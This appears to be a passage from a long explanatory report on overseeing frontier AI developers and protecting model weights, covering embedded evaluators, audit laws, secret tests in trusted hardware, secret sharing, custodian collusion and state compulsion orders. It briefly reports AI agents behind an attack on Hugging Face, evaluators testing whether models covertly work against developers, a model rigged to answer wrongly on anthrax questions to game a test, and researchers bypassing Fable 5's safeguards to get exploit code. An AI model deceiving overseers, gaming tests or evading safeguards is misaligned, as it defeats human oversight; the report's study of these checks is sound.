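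Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, had begun to receive such access and would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. One of its conditions for independence is that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, so it wouldn't be paying them, though they would still depend on donors.

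OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject and terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of trial-and-error training | Sets its own priorities within that run |
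| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, unpaid; OpenAI approves its staff and its access |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The four assessors mostly examine different questions, so they don't provide four opinions on the same one. METR and Apollo Research overlap somewhat, since both study behaviour that arises in training. All four assignments concern how models behave and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI has announced no embedded assessor for custody risks, such as someone copying the weights or reading customers' prompts.

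Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a way to make such gaps visible. The developer lists specific claims about safety, and evaluators try to verify or disprove each one, so any claim that nobody has examined is easy to spot. If the list included "no single administrator can export the weights", the developer would have to find somebody to check it.

The terms let OpenAI block its assessors in many ways. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI decides on every request for more access, can ask for redactions, and does not allow publication of results about models it uses only internally. But Transluce can say publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it can take a dispute to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also get the unredacted report. Transluce says its access is not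 "employee-like". According to Apollo Research's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Critics object most to the limits on whom the assessors can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this work has no standards yet and that it expects to give assessors deeper access over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance. Employees may still hesitate to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three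 people for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believed they were dismissed for their contact with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed that this was the reason.

A small team of auditors with good access still gets more material than it can read. Three researchers had six days on the premises to investigate OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment was "significantly worse" than a human researcher's. If several auditors use the same model to read the same records, they will share its mistakes.

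### What the laws ask for

Six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September that commits each of them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A single auditor or evaluator is enough to meet that wording. OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of keeping this commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

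Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises state laws that go further. Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year, and sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results. In California, SB 813 requires a state agency to convene groups that will set standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors and bans anyone not on it from auditing AI systems. Virginia has only ordered a study of licensing.

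The summary mentions no requirement in any of these states to hire a second auditor, and no rule that stops developers from choosing or paying their own auditors. California will decide who is allowed to audit, but Gujarat did that too, and its certified auditors kept reporting dirty plants as clean. Certification can exclude incompetent auditors, but it doesn't give competent ones a reason to report bad results.

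### Secret tests on a secret model

Developers limit access partly because each auditor is one more organisation that could leak the weights. Auditors have secrets of their own, because a developer that sees the test questions in advance can train its model to pass. A TEE can protect both:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a small program that loads a model, puts the questions to it and reports a score. Both read its code.
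2. A TEE starts the program and, through attested key release, decrypts the developer's weights and the auditor's questions, which neither shows the other.
3. The program runs the test, signs the score together with a hash of the weights, and erases everything else.

The hash lets the auditor check later that the model in service is the one that was tested. Five auditors could each bring a secret test without the developer giving any of them the weights, so this is one way to add auditors with little loss of confidentiality.

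The score itself reveals information about the test questions. A developer could submit a model rigged to answer wrongly whenever a question mentions anthrax. If the score falls from 900 to 860 out of 1,000, at least 40 of the questions mention anthrax. Auditors can prevent most of this leakage by rounding the scores and allowing only a few attempts.

The two sides also have to agree on whose machine to use, because whoever hosts the TEE can attack it with an interposer. An auditor that hosts it could steal the developer's weights, and a developer that hosts it could learn the auditor's questions. The developer will usually insist on hosting, because the auditor can write new questions but the developer can't take back stolen weights.

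Such tests suit questions that someone can write in advance and put to a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks appear while a company is still using a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, so even five secret tests of the finished model would miss them.

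## When separate providers fail together

The four reviews of Venice's encryption missed the same flaw because the reviewers used the same method. Providers can have weaknesses in common too. If one stolen password or one faulty program exposes the shares of several custodians, an attacker needs far fewer break-ins than the threshold was meant to require.

### What one common event does to the odds

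Suppose a developer uses three providers, and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of getting into each of them in a given year. If every provider has a full copy of the weights, the attacker needs to get into only one, and the chance is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. Under a 2-of-3 rule the attacker needs at least two, and the chance is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.73%. Under a 3-of-3 rule the attacker needs all three, and the chance is 0.05³, or 0.0125%.

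These figures assume that the break-ins are independent. Now add a 3% chance of a common-cause failure, one event that reaches all three providers at once. The developer escapes only if that event does not happen and the separate break-ins also fall short:

total risk = 1 − 0.97 × (1 − risk from separate break-ins)

| Arrangement | Separate break-ins only | With the common event |
|---|---|---|
| Three full copies | 14.3% | 16.8% |
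| 2-of-3 shares | 0.73% | 3.7% |
| 3-of-3 shares | 0.0125% | 3.0% |

The inputs are invented, so these results are useful for comparing the rows but don't estimate the risk of a real service. Without the common event, moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3 makes theft 58 times less likely. When the common event is included, the same move lowers the risk by less than a fifth, and even a 5-of-5 rule would leave the risk at 3.0%. Cutting the chance of the common event from 3% to 1% would help much more, lowering the 3-of-3 risk to 1.0%. Splitting is still worthwhile, since a single provider exposed to both dangers would have a risk of nearly 8%.

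Years without a joint failure are weak evidence that such failures are rare. If an event that makes all three providers fail together has a 3% chance of happening each year, they still have a 74% chance of going ten years without one.

### Which custodians can fall together

A threshold rule treats all custodians alike. An adversary structure is more precise, because it lists the sets of parties that one attacker could control at the same time. Suppose one company owns providers A and B, and another owns C. The list then contains {A, B} and {C}, and the rules compare as follows:

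| Rule | Can the owner of A and B get the secret? | Can the owner of C? | Which custodians can the developer afford to lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-3 | Yes | Yes | Any two |
| 2-of-3 | Yes | No | Any one |
| 3-of-3 | No | No | None |
| C and either A or B | No | No | A or B, but not both |

If an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking into each company, the 2-of-3 rule has a risk of 5%, about seven times the 0.73% calculated for three independent providers. The rule in the last row is easy to set up, although it isn't a threshold rule. The developer splits the secret into two shares, gives one to C, and gives copies of the other to A and B. An attacker must break into both companies, as under the 3-of-3 rule, but the developer can still recover the secret if A or B goes out of business.

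### Computing on shares takes more independence

A stored secret is safe as long as no set on the list can recover it. *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation*, by Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer, proves a stricter condition for computing on shares. Semi-honest parties can compute any function with secrecy that no amount of computing power can break if and only if no two sets on the list together include all the parties. Here {A, B} and {C} together include all three providers, so the providers can store a key safely under a 3-of-3 rule but can't run every computation with this kind of secrecy.

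For example, two companies may want to find out whether both favour a merger, without a company that opposes it learning the other's view. If the first company is against, the messages between them must then look the same whether the second is for or against. The same applies with the roles reversed. Each company's messages depend only on its own view and the messages it has received. Therefore, if a change in the second company's view makes no visible difference to the messages when the first is against, it makes none when the first is in favour either. The messages look the same in all four cases, so the companies cannot find out that they both want to merge.

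Adding an independent third party solves the problem. When providers A and B multiplied 6 by 7 in shares, a separate dealer supplied the random triple. The list of possible failures was {A}, {B} and {dealer}, and no two of these sets cover all three parties. If A had owned the dealer, the two could have failed together, and {A, dealer} and {B} would have covered all three.

The condition is stricter when providers may act maliciously. Perfect security then requires that no three sets on the list of providers that could be corrupted together cover all the providers. If all providers are equally likely to cheat, fewer than a third of them may be corrupt (Hirt and Tschudi, 2013), so it takes four independent providers to withstand one that cheats.

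Computational cryptography, which relies on problems that nobody can solve in practice, relaxes these conditions. In the merger example, the messages would differ between the four cases, but neither company would have the computing power to work out how. For semi-honest parties the restriction disappears, so two providers can also make their own triples with encryption. For malicious parties, Hirt and Tschudi report that the restriction relaxes from three sets to two. If the parties also accept that a cheat may halt the computation, they can keep their inputs secret without that restriction.

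*Best of Both Worlds* combines unconditional and computational security. Its protocols are unconditionally secure as long as the attacker controls only a set of parties on the list. If the attacker controls more parties than expected, the protocols are still computationally secure. This protects the inputs of parties the attacker doesn't control, but it can't protect a model whose shares are all held by providers the attacker controls.

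Hirt and Maurer showed that for some complicated lists of which parties might fail together, the length of every secure protocol grows exponentially with the number of parties.

### Shared administrators, chips and compilers

To write an accurate list, a developer has to find out what its providers have in common. Providers with separate owners may still hire the same administrator. Dauterman and colleagues describe companies such as Blockdaemon, Alchemy and Figment, which run blockchain nodes for others. One such company can control a large fraction of a shared ledger's nodes, even if the ledger has many independent members. The developer itself can also be the common administrator. If it rents and manages a server in each of three clouds, a thief with the developer's password can collect every share.

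Some organisations are becoming standard partners. The Internet Security Research Group, the non-profit that issues free website certificates through Let's Encrypt, helped Mozilla split its Firefox statistics. It also ran one of the two servers that collected statistics on COVID-19 exposure notifications, and the National Institutes of Health ran the other. It then announced Divvi Up, a service in which it acts as the second party for anyone who wants to collect statistics this way. This saves each customer from having to find a partner, but an attacker who broke into the group would have half of what they needed to read every customer's data.

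Protected chips also come from only a few makers. Dauterman and colleagues point out that a system with many custodians has to use the same type of hardware for several of them, so one flaw could expose all of those custodians. Even using different makes may not help, since the DDRop attack worked against both Intel's and AMD's chips.

Software is often the least visible dependency that providers share. NEAR AI, Phala and Venice's encrypted service compete with one another but build on the same component. Dauterman and colleagues say that protecting against a bug in shared code would take either different implementations or formal verification, a mathematical proof that the code does what it should. But a second implementation of AI serving software would probably round numbers in a different order, so auditors could no longer catch tampering by checking that two providers' answers match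 exactly.

A compromised build tool can add a back door that careful reviewers won't find in the source code. In "Reflections on Trusting Trust", published in 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler (the program that turns source code into a working program) with a hidden rule that added a back door whenever it compiled the login program. The compiler also added the hidden rule again whenever it compiled a clean copy of its own source code, so the source code of both programs showed no sign of tampering. If everyone who rebuilds an AI server's software uses the same compromised compiler, their fingerprints will match even though every copy contains the back door.

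A developer can turn these dependencies into an adversary structure by going through them one at a time. This example uses three imaginary providers:

| Dependency | A | B | C | Who can fall together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Company 1 | Company 2 | Company 3 | Nobody |
| Administrator | Own staff | A contractor | The same contractor | B and C |
| Cloud | Cloud 1 | Cloud 1 | Cloud 2 | A and B |
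| Chip maker | Intel | AMD | Intel | A and C |
| Serving software | Program X | Program X | Program X | All three |
| Compiler | Compiler Y | Compiler Y | Compiler Y | All three |

These providers are independent in ownership, but a 2-of-3 rule could still fail in five of the six rows, and a 3-of-3 rule could fail in the last two. A full table would need more rows, including one for governments with legal power over several providers.

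### Two accounts in one cloud

People who build multi-party computation systems disagree about whether the parties can share a cloud. Liu and colleagues do not count two accounts with the same provider as distributed trust, because one dishonest employee could read the memory of both. They add that customers who all trust the same cloud do not need multi-party computation and could use a clean room at a fraction of the cost. A clean room is a service that pools several customers' data and releases only the results the customers have agreed on.

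In practice, the separation between parties is often weaker. Liu and colleagues cite commercial systems in which one administrator controls every party's servers, on the theory that physically separate machines are enough. They also cite GigaDORAM, a 2023 system that one of them, Rafail Ostrovsky, helped to write, as an example of research that assumes separate accounts in a single data centre. Many other researchers put the parties in different regions of the same cloud. Liu and colleagues suspect that weaker arrangements became popular because these protocols run so much faster over a local network.

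Separate accounts protect against some attackers. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of stealing the password to any one account, and someone inside the cloud company has a 1% chance of turning dishonest. With everything in one account, the risk is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or 6.0%. If the developer splits the secret between two accounts with different administrators, the risk falls to 1 − 0.99 × 0.9975, or 1.2%. Adding more accounts can't bring it below 1%, because a dishonest insider could reach them all. Splitting the secret therefore helps a developer that is worried about its own passwords, but Liu and colleagues are right that it gives no protection from the cloud company.

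### Whether reputation prevents collusion

Even providers with nothing in common could decide to combine their shares. Papers that rely on two clouds often argue that the companies have too much to lose. *SEDML* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a way for organisations such as hospitals to help label someone else's data without revealing their own. Each hospital's model votes on a label, and two servers at different cloud companies count the votes, with each server holding only a share of each vote. If the companies combined their shares, they could see how each hospital's model had voted, which might reveal something about its patients. Gao and colleagues assume they won't, because established companies have the "least incentives to risk their reputations". Liu and colleagues argue similarly that the damage from exposure would probably outweigh the value of the stolen data.

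Neither paper tests the claim, and it depends on how likely exposure is. A company that cares only about money will collude if

gain > chance of exposure × loss if exposed

Suppose exposure would cost a cloud company $3 billion. If the hospitals' votes are worth $1 million to it, a one-in-3,000 chance of exposure is enough to deter it. If a model's weights are worth $300 million, the chance has to be at least 10%.

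Collusion between custodians may well go undetected, because it leaves so little trace. To share a key, one custodian only has to send another a few dozen bytes. The service keeps giving correct answers and its logs keep growing correctly. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) write that such leaks are "often impossible to detect". If the stolen model later turns up, the owner still has to work out whether the custodians colluded, an intruder robbed them or the host copied the weights from memory. Even when someone finds out, customers may not hear about it. OpenRouter, for example, did not name the three hosts it dropped over data incidents.

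Reputation also restrains a company more than its employees. An engineer who can copy a share may accept a bribe far smaller than the damage to the employer. Two companies' managements are less likely to collude, since several people at rival firms would have to keep quiet for years. The argument in *SEDML* is therefore reasonable for official policy at large companies handling data of modest value. It is much weaker for one dishonest engineer at each company, or for secrets as valuable as a frontier model.

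### Shares that identify who leaked them

Cryptographers have tried to make collusion leave evidence, so that it is more likely to be exposed. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) illustrates the problem with an example. Alice has split a secret among several servers, one of them run by Bob, who is short of money. A buyer advertises $100 for each share and supplies a program that disguises a share before the server hands it over. Another program can recover the secret from enough disguised shares. If Bob is the only seller, the buyer learns nothing and Alice is not harmed. If many others sell, Bob loses $100 by refusing and does not protect Alice.

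Bob also has little to fear from a court. With ordinary secret sharing, Alice made his share herself, so she could have produced any evidence against him on her own. A traceable scheme has to let her prove a real leak without letting her frame an honest server. Goyal and colleagues do this by building each server's share from two parts:

- Bob's computer creates one part through a joint computation with Alice's, and Alice never sees it. If she can later show a court information about this part, it must have leaked from Bob.
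- The other part depends on a secret that only Alice knows. It lets her trace the leak by running the buyer's program many times on altered versions of what Bob sold, and using the results to extract information about Bob's part.

Alice needs both of the buyer's programs and the disguised shares. She might get them if the police arrest the buyer, the buyer resells them, or the buyer was working for her all along. The method requires a threshold of at least four and may still fail, but it means Bob can no longer be sure that selling is safe.

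The same authors extended the method to computation. During a computation, the servers hold shares of every intermediate result as well as of the original data. All of these shares have to be traceable, because the servers could sell any others without being traced. In *Traceable Secret Sharing*, Boneh, Partap and Rotem (2024) developed more efficient versions. In *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*, Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025) consider rules that aren't simple thresholds, such as "C and either A or B".

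Tracing in the 2021 scheme does not work if the servers run a multi-party computation among themselves and give the buyer only the recovered secret, not their shares. Secret sharing with "snitching", which Stefan Dziembowski and three colleagues introduced in 2024, covers this case. Recovering the secret requires calculating a large number of hashes, and the scheme assumes that nobody can do this quickly inside a multi-party computation. Colluders who don't trust one another therefore can't recover the secret in reasonable time without giving one of them proof that another took part. That party can send the proof to a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds the custodians' deposits and automatically fines the guilty one. Bormet and colleagues strengthened the scheme so that it still works when the colluders have a trusted go-between.

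### Races to report

Gong, Kate and colleagues object in *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* (2025) that colluders may use a channel nobody has thought of, so their mechanism makes no assumption about how the parties collude. The first custodian to prove that it knows something about the secret wins a reward, and the others pay a penalty. Suppose any three of five custodians can recover the secret by combining their shares, and three of them consider doing so. Each would then want to report first, but only one could, so a custodian that doubts it would be the fastest does better to refuse.

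The race to report happens only if at least two colluders care about the money. If two of the three are malicious and don't mind losing their deposits, the third can join them, report first and collect the reward. The two custodians who didn't collude also lose their deposits, because the mechanism can't distinguish them from those who did.

The scheme by Gong and colleagues can protect innocent custodians by letting fewer groups recover the secret. With seven custodians, a 3-of-7 rule allows 35 groups of three. The scheme allows only seven of these groups, chosen so that every pair of custodians belongs to exactly one. If two members of a colluding group come forward, the third is known. Extra rules deal with cases where several groups collude at once. However, three absent custodians can be enough to block recovery, whereas blocking it under a 3-of-7 rule would take five. In this example,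 the deterrent also works only if none of the custodians is malicious.

Similar contracts can protect repeated computation, where two clouds could agree to return the same wrong answer so that a referee sees no disagreement. In *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017), both clouds sign a contract that penalises cheating. They may also have a secret contract with each other that punishes whoever backs out. The customer therefore offers a third contract to the first cloud that reports the plot. That cloud submits the agreed wrong answer, which satisfies its partner, and then gives the customer the right one. The customer raises a dispute, a trusted third party decides it, and the informer is compensated for its penalty. The informer doesn't need strong evidence because the third party bases its decision on the answers, whereas copying a model's weights produces no wrong answer to examine.

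### Custodians with nothing to lose

All these methods depend on punishment, and a custodian that has already lost its deposit no longer has a reason to behave. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (2019) proposes publishing that custodian's share. A 3-of-5 rule then becomes 2-of-4, so the remaining custodians still have a reason to be honest, but an attacker needs one fewer share.

The deposits would also have to be very large. If a model is worth $300 million to a thief, a custodian with a $1 million deposit will not be hard to bribe. Few organisations could afford a deposit that matched the model's value, and those that could are mostly the large cloud companies a developer might be trying not to depend on.

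Custodians in the same trust domain also won't race to report each other. Bormet and colleagues assume that no large group of parties trust one another, but two subsidiaries of one company do, and their owner would have to pay any fine. An intruder who steals shares from several custodians has no deposit at stake, and neither does a government that orders them to hand over their shares. If the theft is discovered, the robbed custodians pay the fines.

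## How states can compel providers

A government that wants a key held by three custodians can send each of them a compulsion order instead of bribing them or breaking into their buildings. A compulsion order is a legal demand that a provider hand over data, change a system, stop a service or keep silent. If all three custodians are in the government's territory, it can send all three orders on the same day.

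A state might demand any of these things:

- stored data, such as prompts, logs or an encrypted file of weights
- a key, or a share of one
- future interception, meaning copies of new prompts as they arrive
- changed software, such as a version of the program that leaks what it reads
- silence towards customers, other custodians and the public
- an end to service, for one customer or for everyone

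### What one order obtains

The table shows how many organisations a state has to order under each design, assuming that they obey and that no two of them share an owner.

| Design | To get what already exists | To intercept or change software | To keep it secret | To stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key split t-of-n | One order yields a useless share. It takes t for the key and usually one more for the encrypted file | One, to the host, which has the decrypted weights in memory | Each organisation ordered | One, to the host, or n − t + 1 custodians to block the next start |
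| MPC between two providers | One yields random-looking numbers. Two yield everything the providers kept | Two | Both providers | One |
| TEE | One, to the host, yields encrypted files | One, to the software's author for a leaky version, or to the host for a physical attack | The author or host, and anyone who would notice a new fingerprint | One, to the host |
| Relay and AI service | One yields senders' addresses, or any texts the service kept. Two link them | Two, to get addresses and texts together | Both companies | One |
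| Log with ten witnesses, of which seven must sign | None, because the log is public | The log's operator and at least four witnesses, to show one user a false history | The same five | One, to the log's operator, but this blocks only updates |
| Outside auditors | One yields whatever that auditor kept | None, because auditors don't run the system | Every auditor who would notice | None, or one if every auditor must approve |

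A state will normally choose the easiest route. For a model in service, that means ordering the host and ignoring the custodians.

A developer's contracts with its custodians can also undo the protection of splitting custody. American courts can order a company to produce anything in its "possession, custody, or control", and control usually includes things the company has a legal right to get back. If a developer can recall its shares from five custodians whenever it likes, a court may order the developer to recall them all, without needing a separate order for each custodian.

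In most of the systems described so far, the providers are under the jurisdiction of a single government. The clouds and chip makers that Signal used are all American, and so are Fastly and Cloudflare, which run Apple's relays.

### Warrants, secret letters and a mail company's key

In American criminal cases, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets out what investigators need to get data from a provider. They normally need a warrant to read messages, which requires convincing a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. A subpoena, which no judge has to approve in advance, is enough for a customer's name and payment details. Many other records require a court order based on "specific and articulable facts". A judge can forbid the provider from telling the customer, for example if the customer might destroy evidence. The provider can ask the court to narrow or cancel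 the demand, and customers can't sue it for obeying.

The CLOUD Act of 2018, which settled a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, requires providers subject to American law to produce data they control, wherever it is stored. The act did not lower the threshold for getting a warrant. The Justice Department describes it as neutral on encryption because it creates no new power to make providers decrypt data. A host that has only encrypted weights can comply by handing over the encrypted file.

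The FBI can demand some records without a judge's approval by issuing a national security letter, in which a senior official certifies that the records are relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. The FBI can use the letter to obtain a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records, but not the content of messages. If the FBI certifies that disclosure could cause certain harms, it can also forbid the company to reveal the letter. The company may consult a lawyer and challenge both the demand and the gag. If the company objects to the gag, the government has 30 days to ask a court to uphold it. The FBI might be able to get a relay's customer records this way, although it is less clear that a log of network addresses would count as a record it can demand.

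An order for a key can expose far more people than an order for one person's data. In 2013 the FBI wanted information about a single user of Lavabit, an encrypted email service with about 400,000 users. A court ordered Lavabit to hand over the private key that protected all its users' connections and fined it $5,000 a day until it did. The owner gave up the key and closed the company. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding, mainly because he had not raised his most important objections in time, so it did not rule on whether the government may demand such a key.

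With threshold decryption, custodians could obey an order for one file without giving up the master key.

American courts also have not settled whether they can order a company to change its software. In 2016 a judge used the All Writs Act of 1789 to order Apple to write a version of the iPhone's operating system without limits on guessing a passcode, so that the FBI could open a phone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino. Apple objected, and the FBI dropped the case after someone else opened the phone. A similar order could require a company like Signal to write a version of its enclave software that doesn't count guesses. Users' phones would reject that version unless the company also changed the app, so the order would have to cover the app too.

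### Section 702 after it expired

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States without a separate warrant for each target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence approve a collection programme for up to a year. A special court, which meets mostly in secret, reviews the programme's rules but not the individual targets. The agencies then send directives to American providers, which must give whatever help is necessary and keep the collection secret. The statute protects providers from lawsuits for complying.

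In 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider, which had covered phone companies, internet companies and others with access to communications. It now also covers "any other service provider" with access to equipment that is or may be used to transmit or store communications, except for places such as hotels, homes, libraries and restaurants. Congress made the change after the surveillance court ruled that one unnamed company, which press reports said was a data centre, fell outside the old definition.

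The new definition matters for split custody because it depends on access to equipment. The owner of a colocation building might therefore qualify, as might a custodian that stores keys on its own servers. The definition also includes a provider's employees and agents. However, the power is for acquiring foreign intelligence from the communications of foreign targets, so it applies more clearly to a foreign user's prompts than to the weights of an American company's model.

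The authority was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reports a ten-day extension, and Congress later passed another short one. Negotiations then collapsed over President Trump's choice of an acting director of national intelligence, and the authority lapsed on 12 June.

Collection continued because the surveillance court had already approved the current programme, and that approval outlasts the statute. It runs until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). Companies that refuse to take part still risk fines of $250,000 a day (KIOS, *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*, 2026), and the court has 30 days to resolve a company's challenge.

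Some phone companies were less sure of their position and warned that they could not be expected to bear the legal risk once the statute expired, according to Grayer, Kim and DeChalus's *FISA* (2026). In November the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* He still wanted Congress to renew the law soon so that companies would not start refusing. Congress had not done so by late November, and supporters hoped to attach the renewal to a larger bill. So until March, a custodian would be unwise to treat the lapse as protection.

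Secrecy makes these orders hard to contest in public. Yahoo challenged directives under an earlier version of the law and lost in 2008, but the public didn't learn that the company was Yahoo until 2013. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary, describes a more recent ruling that remained undisclosed, in which the surveillance court reportedly criticised agencies for using filters to look up Americans' messages without logging the searches. The FBI's director says that over 99% of its searches follow the rules, but that figure can't include any searches that weren't logged.

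### Britain's notices to Apple

British law is more explicit about making providers change their systems. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires it to build or keep the means of carrying out future warrants. The notice can require the operator to remove encryption that it applied itself. The term "telecommunications operator" covers many online services, including some run from abroad.

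The minister must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, consult the operator, and take account of cost, technical feasibility and the number of users affected. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve it. An operator that objects can ask for a review by the minister, who then takes advice from a technical board and a judicial commissioner. Since Parliament amended the law in 2024, an operator has had to leave its existing means of access in place during the review. The operator can't reveal the notice without the minister's permission. Even with a notice in place, the police need a warrant or another authorisation to obtain anyone's data.

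In early 2025 the press reported that ministers had given Apple a notice covering Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to most iCloud data only on the user's devices. Apple said it would not build a back door. In February it stopped offering the setting to new British users and said that existing users would have to turn it off. Apple also brought a case before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted even the existence of the case kept secret, but the tribunal refused in April.

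In August 2025 the American director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The press reported in October that ministers had issued a second notice, this time limited to British users' data.

Advanced Data Protection works on the same principle as Signal's newer backups. The encryption prevented Apple from simply handing over the contents. But Apple still decided which kinds of encryption its customers could choose, so pressure on one company was enough to remove the setting for a whole country. The developer of a split system is vulnerable to the same pressure if it can replace the system with an ordinary one in an update.

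### China's duty to cooperate

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with the state's intelligence work, and to keep the secrets they learn in the process. Intelligence agencies can request help from an individual employee as well as a company. People who obstruct the work can receive a warning or up to 15 days' detention, or face prosecution if the obstruction is a crime.

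The Data Security Law of 2021 adds that organisations must cooperate when the police or state security agencies collect data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The agencies must follow "strict approval" procedures, but the law does not require a court's approval. Companies that refuse can be fined up to 500,000 yuan. Organisations also need official permission before they give data stored in China to a foreign court or police force. The Counterterrorism Law of 2015 requires telecommunications and internet companies to help security agencies with decryption.

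Scholars disagree about how far China's intelligence law reaches. Its defenders point out that it requires agencies to act lawfully and respect people's rights, and that many other countries also require companies to help with surveillance. The clearest difference from the American and British systems is that no independent body can refuse an order. A person can complain about an abuse to the agency's superiors, but a company has little realistic chance of overturning a national security demand in court. Using two Chinese custodians therefore gives a developer very little protection from the Chinese state, even if the two are fierce competitors.

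### Twenty million conversations

A state's courts can also compel disclosure on behalf of a private party. *The New York Times* and other publishers, who are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to delete. That duty ended in September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers and experts 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026.

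This was ordinary civil compulsion. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents that are relevant and proportionate to the case, without having to show evidence of a crime or a threat to national security. OpenAI could object openly and appeal, and its users knew about the orders. The court also limited who could see the conversations.

The first order did not affect business customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI kept no logs of their conversations. If customers hold their own logs, as under the monitoring systems that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026, the publishers would have to demand the logs from each customer. This would also slow down honest plaintiffs, and a newspaper with a good claim might never find out how often a model copied its articles.

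### Why Fable 5 went dark

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Three days later, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government gave no specific details of its concern.

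The order relied on export controls, which regulate the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Under these rules, releasing technology to a foreigner in California can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of export control powers of this kind.

Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was that researchers at Amazon had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested older, weaker models and found that they could do the same.

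The administration blamed Anthropic's behavior. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the company had been unwilling to address the concerns, which had damaged trust. This may be true, but it doesn't answer Anthropic's point that other models could do the same things.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster reports of misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Silicon Sands News (2026) adds that the Commerce Department kept the power to reimpose the controls. The article also cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits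 on foreigners' access to China's best models.

Customers could normally get Fable from Anthropic or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. A single order to the developer ended their access through all of these channels. To be ready for a similar order, a customer needs a second model from another developer, preferably one that the same government can't switch off.

### Contracts and licences

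A government can put pressure on a company without ordering it to do anything. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones, which the company opposed. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Under this designation, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work.

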